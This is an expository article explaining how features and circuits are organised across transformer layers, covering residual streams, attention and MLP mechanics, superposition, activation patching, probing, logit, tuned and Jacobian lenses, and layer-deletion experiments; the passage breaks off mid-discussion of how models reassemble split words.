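# How features and circuits are organised across the layers of transformer language models

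## What a transformer layer reads and writes

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It is a stack of layers with the same design but different learned weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Designers choose the number of layers and what each contains, but training determines what each layer does. Training adjusts all the weights together, and the work ends up divided among the layers to some extent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that division afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of how a model's parameters, and the activations they produce on a given input, lead to its output.

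The idea that layers form a hierarchy came to the field from image recognition. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus inspected the filters of an image classifier and found that early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. A similar hierarchy in a language model would run from word forms in the early layers to meaning in the later ones. However, every later layer can read a transformer layer's output, not just the next one, and this changes what a hierarchy could mean.

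### From a token to a score

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model continues with "Rome". The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector of several hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream: the vector kept at each token position, to which every layer adds its output and from which every later layer reads. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and then its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. If hₗ is the stream as it enters the layer, the stream that leaves it is

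hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + attention + MLP

where the attention heads read hₗ and the MLP reads hₗ plus what the heads have just added. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, converts them into probabilities.

Each layer adds its outputs to the stream without overwriting what is already there. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the embedding and all earlier attention and MLP outputs. When a component multiplies the stream by its input weights, the multiplication distributes over this sum, so the component receives a separate contribution from the embedding and from each earlier layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this to define virtual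 weights, the product of an earlier component's output weights and a later component's input weights. They describe how far the later component reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. A later component's use of an earlier one's output is called composition. One path skips every layer and runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding, so it can carry only statistics about which token follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

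Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) analysed a mechanism in two language models that suppresses selected items from the context, and found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, with as many again in later layers. Connections therefore interfere with one another. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer, where the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Pruning the least effective 70% of that model's virtual weights raised its prediction error by only 0.01 nats. Showing that a model relies on a connection takes an intervention,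 because a large virtual weight shows only that the connection is possible.

The sum splits a finished computation into its additive parts, but it does not predict what a change to the stream will do. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 does not simply shift by v, because every layer in between computes a non-linear function of its altered input. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises this objection to loose talk of linearity.

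Part of the non-linearity comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP block reads it. For a fixed input, this is close to a linear map with one scaling factor, and most analyses fold it into the neighbouring weights. Because of this rescaling, each contribution's influence depends on its size relative to everything else in the stream. The stream's norm, or length, tends to grow with depth as layers add to it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that later layers must therefore write increasingly large updates to change the representation appreciably, which biases models towards weak late layers.

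Some recent models no longer use a plain sum of layer outputs. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four parallel residual streams and learned mixing between them, a modified form of the design in *mHC* (2025). The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses Attention Residuals, a method that *Depth Memory* (2026) credits to the Kimi team. In this method, each layer takes a sum of earlier outputs with learned weights instead of a fixed weight of one. In both designs, later layers can still read the outputs of earlier ones, but virtual weights as defined in 2021 leave out the learned mixing.

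### Where a head looks and what it copies

The attention heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Each head performs two separable operations. The query-key operation determines which positions the head reads from. The head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and applies a softmax to get attention weights that sum to one. The output-value operation determines what the head copies from those positions. The head computes a value vector at each position, averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and maps the result back into the stream at the current position.

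Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two parts separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model once, recording where every head attends, and then running it again with those attention patterns frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the model's non-linearity is in computing the attention patterns.

The separation causes errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head has learned to raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At the token "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep". What it copies depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in either case, which also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this type.

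Other heads can also use a head's output, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a notation for this. A copying head turns a feature X at the position it attends to into say(X), which makes the model more likely to output X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X), which means that the previous token was X. A later head can use prev(X) to form its queries, keys or values. These are the three kinds of composition, and induction heads arise from such composition.

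### What an MLP neuron detects and adds

An MLP, also known as a feed-forward layer, looks at one position at a time. Each of its neurons has two vectors of weights. The key vector k is compared with the incoming stream x by a dot product, and a non-linear function f (in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) turns the result into the neuron's activation. The layer then adds the neuron's value vector v to the stream, multiplied by that activation. Leaving out constant terms,

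MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

with one term per neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that keys detect patterns in the text and values favour the tokens likely to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 randomly chosen neurons they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to describe whatever recurred. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military passages ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

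Recurring word sequences, which students labelled shallow, dominated layers 1 to 9, while patterns of topic or meaning became more prominent in layers 10 to 16. In a second test, deleting the last token of a passage reduced neuron activations less in upper layers than in lower ones, which is consistent with this shift.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the output embeddings to find its top-scoring token, and compared this with the token that followed the neuron's strongest training example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and matched in at most about 3.5% of cases in higher layers. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but most neurons still can't be interpreted this way. A single neuron usually doesn't determine the layer's output either. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least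 68% of examples the top token of the layer's total output differed from that of every individual neuron. "Memory" is a fair name for the arithmetic, but the layer combines many stored entries rather than returning one.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's computation, represented as a direction in activation space. For example, one direction might represent "this text is in French" and another "this noun is plural". The activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions present, each scaled by its strength. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature's strength should change the related behaviour. They also treat the idea that each feature has a single direction as an approximation, since some features spread across several interacting subspaces.

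Features often don't correspond to individual neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. Feature A adds 1 to the number and feature B subtracts 1, so a positive value means A and a negative value means B. The scheme fails only when both occur together and cancel, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 inputs if each occurs independently in 1% of them. The readout has to be non-linear, because the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe (a small classifier trained on the activations)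 therefore does not prove that a feature is missing.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. Small networks had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important, at right angles. When features were absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. However, features stored this way interfere with one another, since one active feature looks like a faint trace of others.

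It remains unclear how far this carries over to large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because two neurons will both respond to two perpendicular features if the feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' own. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, were built with superposition in mind, but they too can find interpretable features where there is none. They may also be only modestly more interpretable than neurons in MLPs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the MLPs' own key-value units come close.

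### Testing a circuit

A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The simplest way to test whether a component belongs to a circuit is ablation, which means setting its output to zero, or replacing it with its average over many texts, and seeing what changes. Ablation can't separate the different kinds of information in an activation. For example, an activation at the word "Colosseum" may reflect that the text is English, that the subject is a landmark, and which landmark it is, and ablation removes all of this together.

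Activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another, lets the researcher vary one thing at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of every MLP.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP with the saved version.
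3. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the unpatched run, then repeat for the other MLPs.

If the patch moves the scores towards "Paris", that MLP's output carries information about which landmark the prompt names. This test does not detect components that treat both prompts alike, such as any that establish that the answer should be a place. In their 2022 work on locating and editing facts, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of patching that corrupts the prompt's subject and restores single activations.

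The direction in which activations are copied also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If both words in the prompt are replaced with random ones, restoring the neuron's activation from the clean run brings "Prize" back, because that activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. In the other direction, copying either component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean one breaks the prediction. A researcher who only tried restoring activations would attribute the whole computation to the neuron.

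Redundancy can also make an important head look minor, because when an ablation disables one head, others sometimes take over part of its effect (about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for several kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

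### Three questions about hierarchy

Calling a language model hierarchical can mean at least three things: that more abstract features appear in later layers, that the model computes later features from earlier ones, or that particular functions sit at fixed depths, so someone who found one in one model would know where to look for it in another.

In the Nobel circuit, the neuron cannot work without the head below it. But the pattern it detects, "Peace" preceded by "Nobel", is a fixed word sequence, which the annotators in Geva and colleagues' study would have called shallow. Detecting it one layer up does not make it more abstract. The head must come before the neuron, but neither has to be in a particular layer. In a larger model, the head could be in layer 5 and the neuron in layer 30, and the stream would carry the head's output between them as long as no layer in between cancelled or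 obscured it.

The neuron study found a shift from shallow to semantic patterns, which supports a rise in abstraction in that model, but it recorded only which passages activate each neuron. The television neuron in layer 16 might depend on features computed in the middle layers, or it might respond to a few telling words that attention gathered from embeddings still present in the residual stream. Distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating or patching components in earlier layers and measuring the effect on the neuron. Results from a single 16-layer model also cannot establish whether the shift generally occurs at layer 10, at a relative depth of about 60% (the layer's position divided by the number of layers), or at a place that varies between training runs.

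## Reading an intermediate layer with probes and lenses

At an intermediate layer, the residual stream is a long vector of unlabelled numbers. Most claims about what a language model represents at a given depth rely on one of two ways of reading that vector. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict one chosen property from it, such as a word's part of speech. They can also use a lens, which turns the vector into scores over the model's vocabulary and so produces a ranked list of words.

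### The language pipeline in BERT

The best-known layer-by-layer probing result concerns BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole sentence at once and was trained mainly to fill in masked words, not to predict the next token. Older language software worked as a pipeline in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the grammar, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers encode this information in the same order.

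They froze BERT's weights and trained a separate probe for each of eight labelling tasks. Each probe saw only the vectors for the words it had to label, so anything it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. They measured depth in two ways. For the first, the probe read a weighted sum of all the layers,

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

where h₀ is the embedding, γ sets the overall scale, and the weights s are positive numbers that sum to one. The probe learns these mixing weights as it trains. The average layer number under the weights, which Tenney and colleagues call the centre of gravity, indicates how deep the useful information lies. For the second measure they trained a series of probes, one on the embedding alone, the next on the embedding and layer 1, and so on, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by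 these improvements, gives the expected layer at which a probe first labels an example correctly.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures put five tasks in the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version showed the same general order, and the most important layers for each task were at roughly the same relative depth.

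The two measures gave different results for where in the network this happens. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many examples. Two of the more semantic tasks had nearly uniform mixing weights, which means the probe drew on all layers about equally.

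The order also holds only on average. For the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to organisation, meaning the sports team, after the semantic-role probe had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked. Information from a late stage of the pipeline seems to have corrected a label from an earlier stage.

### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

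A probe can learn a task by itself, using little information from the model. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed detecting this with control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for every "bank" and 2 for every "river". The model cannot have encoded labels that were made up after it was trained, so a probe that scores well has memorised them. The difference between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task, called its selectivity, is a better guide to what the model encodes than accuracy alone. Memorisation is a serious problem for parts of speech, because most words have one usual tag. In one of Tenney and colleagues' datasets, the probe got 89% of the tags right from the embeddings, before any layer had run.

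A probe may also decode information that the model does not use. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

A low mixing weight also doesn't necessarily mean that a layer matters little. Each weight multiplies its layer's vectors, so if the vectors at one layer are twice as long as those at another, half the weight gives a contribution of the same size.

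Later work suggested that the pipeline is less general. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) applied the same technique with labels from different linguistic theories and found that the choice of theory affects the result. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) extended layer-wise probing to models closely related to BERT, which hold linguistic information at different depths. In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence from BERT and concluded that it did not establish a pipeline-like separation of layers.

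Even a robust order would show only that more abstract information appears in later layers. It would not show that BERT builds this information from what earlier layers computed, as in a classical pipeline, where each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input. Tenney and colleagues' measurements would look much the same if BERT worked out coreference without using parts of speech but needed more layers to do it.

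### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Each probe also needs a set of labels chosen in advance, as Bau Lab points out in an online chapter on these methods, so it cannot reveal a property that nobody thought to look for. The logit lens avoids this by using the model's own output vocabulary. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U directly to an intermediate vector:

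logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

Because layers only add to the stream, this is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

The lens gave worse results on other open models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top word was often the input token. On one passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The lens is also systematically biased toward some words. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the distance between the probability distributions of its average output and the model's average final output was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, Pythia models with 160 million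 and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. When the readout changes between two layers, part of the change may therefore come from a decrease in the lens's bias, with no change in the model's own estimate.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Later layers add something to the stream on average, and setting their contribution to zero produces a vector unlike any that the unembedding normally receives. The statistics of the stream also drift, so that the pattern of which coordinates vary together differs more the further apart two layers are. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix Aₗ and a learned constant vector bₗ at each layer:

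tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts A and b until the lens's output is as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's own output instead of human labels, training doesn't push the lens to learn anything the model hasn't learned. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and consistently predicted text better. A lens trained at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers, with modestly worse results. Belrose and colleagues also found that ablating the directions that most affected the lens's output tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

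It is less clear how much a direction's meaning changes with depth. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is compatible with drift in the statistics of the residual stream, which can occur because different features are active at different depths, even if each feature keeps its direction.

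A tuned lens still can't capture a non-linear computation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes an attention head whose output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. Both the direct method and the tuned lens give such a head a low score, though the answer may depend on it. The tuned lens is also trained on the final output, so if an early vector contains hints about the answer, training favours a lens that outputs the likely answer, whatever the model is computing at that point.

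### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a lens from the effect of an activation on later output. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final-layer stream per small change in one coordinate of hₗ. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this matrix and puts the average in place of all the remaining layers:

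Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

The position t′ runs over the current token and every later one, so the lens can pick up a word that the model might output several tokens later. A derivative taken on a single prompt mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model output a word with the direction's particular use in that context. Averaging over a thousand prompts is meant to isolate the general tendency. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the formula reduces to the logit lens when Jₗ is the identity matrix. The J-lens names only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases.

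Like the other lenses, the J-lens shows what is present in a layer but not how the model computed it. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), one contributor separates methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the J-lens in the first group.

### A rotation in two dimensions

Consider a model whose stream has two coordinates and whose vocabulary has two words. The unembedding gives "Rome" the first coordinate as its score and "Paris" the second. Leave out normalisation. At layer l the stream for "The Colosseum is in" is

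hₗ = (0.2, 1)

This model stores "Rome" on the second axis at layer l. The next and last layer adds (0.8, −1.2), giving a final stream of (1, −0.2). The model answers "Rome" with 77% probability.

The logit lens reads (0.2, 1) as it stands and names "Paris", with a probability of 69%. Suppose, however, that the last layer does the same thing to every vector, turning (x, y) into (y, −x). That is a rotation by 90 degrees, and its Jacobian is the matrix

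J = [0 1; −1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying gives Jhₗ = (1, −0.2), so the J-lens names "Rome". A tuned lens trained on enough text would learn the same matrix, with b equal to zero, and would agree.

Now suppose the last layer rotates the stream clockwise on half of all prompts and anticlockwise on the other half, depending on the context. The two Jacobians are J and −J, and their average is zero. The J-lens now gives both words the same score whatever the input, although each prompt's vector still completely determines the answer. Equal scores are correct by Gurnee and colleagues' definition, because the direction isn't consistently linked to one word across contexts. But they don't mean that the model hasn't yet identified which city the prompt is about.

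### Comparing the lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, logit lens and tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. One prompt required the model to identify a planet and then give its colour. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but returned word fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38, which hid the intermediate step.

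For a larger test, they wrote six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appeared neither in the prompt nor in the model's answer. They checked how highly each lens ranked this concept at any layer. The J-lens came first on all six sets, narrowly on two-step questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and by a wide margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on two sets, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

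A high rank does not establish that the model uses the direction the lens has found. The definition of a lens in *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) requires only that the output "maybe" be causally relevant. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also intervened on the model. On two-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one intermediate word for another along J-lens directions also switched the final answer more often, in models of three sizes. These interventions are better evidence than the rankings because the model, not the lens, produces the changed answer.

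Which lens works best depends on what it is used for. When Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token, the tuned lens was best at every depth and the J-lens was worst through most of the network. This helps explain a negative result on small open models. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a 2026 post by a self-described beginner, compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions later, which is harder to dismiss because it averages over later positions by design. However, neither test measured how well the lenses recover intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

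The same post shows how a rank-based measure can mislead. With only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix kept, the J-lens seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but it did so by predicting commas, spaces and other common tokens, with only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts. A rank-based measure rewards this because common tokens are often right.

The choice between a logit lens and a tuned lens matters little for some purposes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help explain closed ones, reports that replacing its logit lens with a tuned lens had no significant effect on its results in an exploratory check on 100 prompts.

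### Blank readouts in early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and the logit lens does no better. The tuned lens predicts the next token somewhat better, but Gurnee and colleagues traced all of that advantage to its constant vector b, which is the same for every input. A sensible-looking early readout can therefore contain no information about the prompt. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that early tuned-lens guesses are mostly very common words that later layers revise, but those guesses may also reflect b rather than the prompt.

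A blank or noisy readout from an early layer has two possible explanations. The layer may not yet contain anything that corresponds to a word the model could say, though it might hold information about spelling, position or grammar that isn't tied to a particular word. Alternatively, the layer may contain such content, but the lens may fail to detect it. The J-lens is more likely to fail in early layers because its derivatives have to pass back through more layers, where errors can accumulate.

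*R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* (2026) provides evidence for the second explanation in open models. The R-lens changes how the backward pass handles some non-linear steps, for example by treating the scaling factor in each layer normalisation as a constant. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" in layer 2 with the R-lens, but not until layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000 at the same layer. Both lenses were applied to the same model in each comparison, so the layer at which a concept first appears in a readout depends partly on the lens.

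Ablations support some of these early readings. In all but two of the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction did. The R-lens's advantage in recovering concepts was largest in the biggest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), and absent in the smallest ones. According to the post, early layers clearly do contain verbalizable content. That holds for some concepts in these models, but the "Japan" reading at "sushi" may be little more than an association with the word itself, and nobody has shown that the early layers of Sonnet 4.5 hold similar content.

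A further revision, the J++ lens, adopts the R-lens's changes and no longer weights every position equally in the average. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In an October 2026 note on preliminary work, Anthropic reported that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

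The R-lens study also used probes to estimate how early a lens could be expected to succeed. In one example, linear probes were trained to tell ten famous athletes apart, and the benchmark was the first layer at which they reached 99% accuracy. R-lens readouts succeeded closer to that layer than J-lens readouts did. But the objection behind control tasks applies here too, because a probe can separate ten athletes by their names alone, before the model has retrieved anything about the sports they play.

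## Early and late layers, and what happens when layers are deleted

Deleting a layer tests whether a model can do without it more directly than probes and lenses, which show what the layer's activations contain. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted the layers of open language models one at a time and found that most deletions did limited damage, except near the first and last layers. Based on this pattern and several other measurements, they proposed that language models process text in four stages.

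### Deleting one layer or swapping two

The main experiment used four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Other measurements covered three more families (Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), bringing the total to 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. The test text was one million tokens from the Pile.

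Lad and colleagues altered the models in two ways, without retraining them. In a deletion, the residual stream passes unchanged from the layer before to the layer after. In a swap, two neighbouring layers run in reverse order. Two numbers then compare the altered model's predictions with those of the intact one. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full probability distributions:

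KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the two models' probabilities for token x, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and large when tokens that are likely under p have very little probability under q.

Models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 predictions after one layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped. Changes to the middle layers did little damage, and swapping did less than deleting. But deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed the same pattern.

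"Robust" is relative here, since 72% agreement means that removing one layer out of dozens changed the top prediction at more than a quarter of positions.

The swaps are evidence against a strict hierarchy in which each layer depends on the one directly before it, but they provide little evidence about longer dependencies. If layers 14 and 15 are swapped, layer 20 still runs after layer 10 and can use layer 10's output.

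Severe damage from deleting a layer is also hard to interpret. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, because it moves each token's vector into the form that the rest of the network uses. Without it, every later layer receives input unlike anything it received in training, so the collapse may be due to this unfamiliar input as much as to the loss of whatever the first layer computes.

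### The four stages and their measured signs

Lad and colleagues also compared the layers' outputs, using a measure of whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar. Neighbouring layers fell into blocks with similar representations. Together with the uneven damage, this suggested that groups of adjacent layers share a function.

| Stage | Proposed function | Measured signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion or swapping; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
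| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning from the context | Probes for word meaning improve; lens readouts remain uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear; lens readouts become more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens become common; MLP outputs are largest |

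For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The effect is modest, since the plotted accuracies lie roughly between 52% and 63% and guessing would give 50%.

The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages comes largely from the logit lens. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among 1,024 has 10 bits. The entropy of the lens's output stayed high through the first half of the network and then declined steadily, while the output moved closer to the model's final distribution. But Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens often fails in the early layers of some models, so part of the early uncertainty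 may come from the lens.

A second result, obtained without a lens, also supports a change near the middle. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared an MLP's output after a swap with its own usual output and with that of the MLP it had replaced. Around the second stage, the output was closer to that of the replaced MLP. In the third stage, MLPs produced much the same output wherever they were placed, and their outputs were nearly perpendicular to those of their neighbours. Layers before the midpoint thus seem to do overlapping work that depends on the state of the stream, while MLPs after it are more specialised. The two models' attention layers differed in the second half of the network, becoming more redundant in GPT-2 and more sensitive to their position in Pythia.

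To test the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran some layers twice, in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7. Repeating a block of five layers from the second half lowered the entropy of the final prediction. Repeating layers at a relative depth of 80% to 90% also improved benchmark scores. These results fit a late process that makes predictions more decisive and can be applied more than once. The growth of MLP outputs towards the end is weaker evidence for such a process, since late layers must write larger vectors to have the same influence.

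Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may occur within one layer, and that the curves average over many tokens, whose individual curves may differ.

### Putting split words back together

A tokenizer often splits a word into pieces that mean little by themselves. To use the word's meaning, the model has to combine information from these pieces, and the last piece is the first position that can attend to all the others. This reassembly is called detokenization, and it is the first of the four stages.

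Lad and colleagues measured how much each layer attends to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Attention in early layers strongly favoured nearby tokens, and this bias weakened with depth. They also compared sequences ending in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences of unrelated tokens. One head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token, which attended most strongly to the first. The unrelated tokens did not produce this pattern. Earlier studies had found neurons that respond to specific sequences of tokens. These neurons could detect a word once attention has brought together information from its tokens.

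Two other groups examined the last token of words that are split into several tokens. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues found that a representation of the whole word becomes decodable at this position in the early to middle layers. They described attention gathering the pieces and MLPs retrieving the word. Feucht and colleagues reported in the same year that this position loses information about the preceding tokens in early layers, as if one item had replaced the separate pieces. Both results concern what researchers can read from the activations, and do not establish which components produce the change.

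Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find those components. They took English words that a model's tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor", and fed them to the model in two pieces, "po" and "or". Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector the intact word produces at the same layer. A similarity near 1 means the model has rebuilt its usual representation of the word.

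When this similarity score was higher, the model was more likely to predict the same next token as it did for the intact word. The predictions matched 78% of the time in the highest-scoring fifth of split words, against 24% in the lowest fifth. Llama 2-7B handled "advanced" well when it was split into "ad" and "vanced", predicting next words such as "technology". When the word was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the final "d" had begun a new word.

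Busigin and Pinter then paired words so that attention and the MLP could be tested separately:

1. Some pairs share the last piece. "Po" + "or" works, while "err" + "or" does not produce a good representation of "error". The embedding at the last position is identical, so any difference has to arrive from the first piece through attention.
2. Other pairs share the first piece. "Fo" + "lder" works and "fo" + "od" does not. Attention has the same first piece to copy from, so the difference has to come mainly from how the MLP combines it with the last piece.

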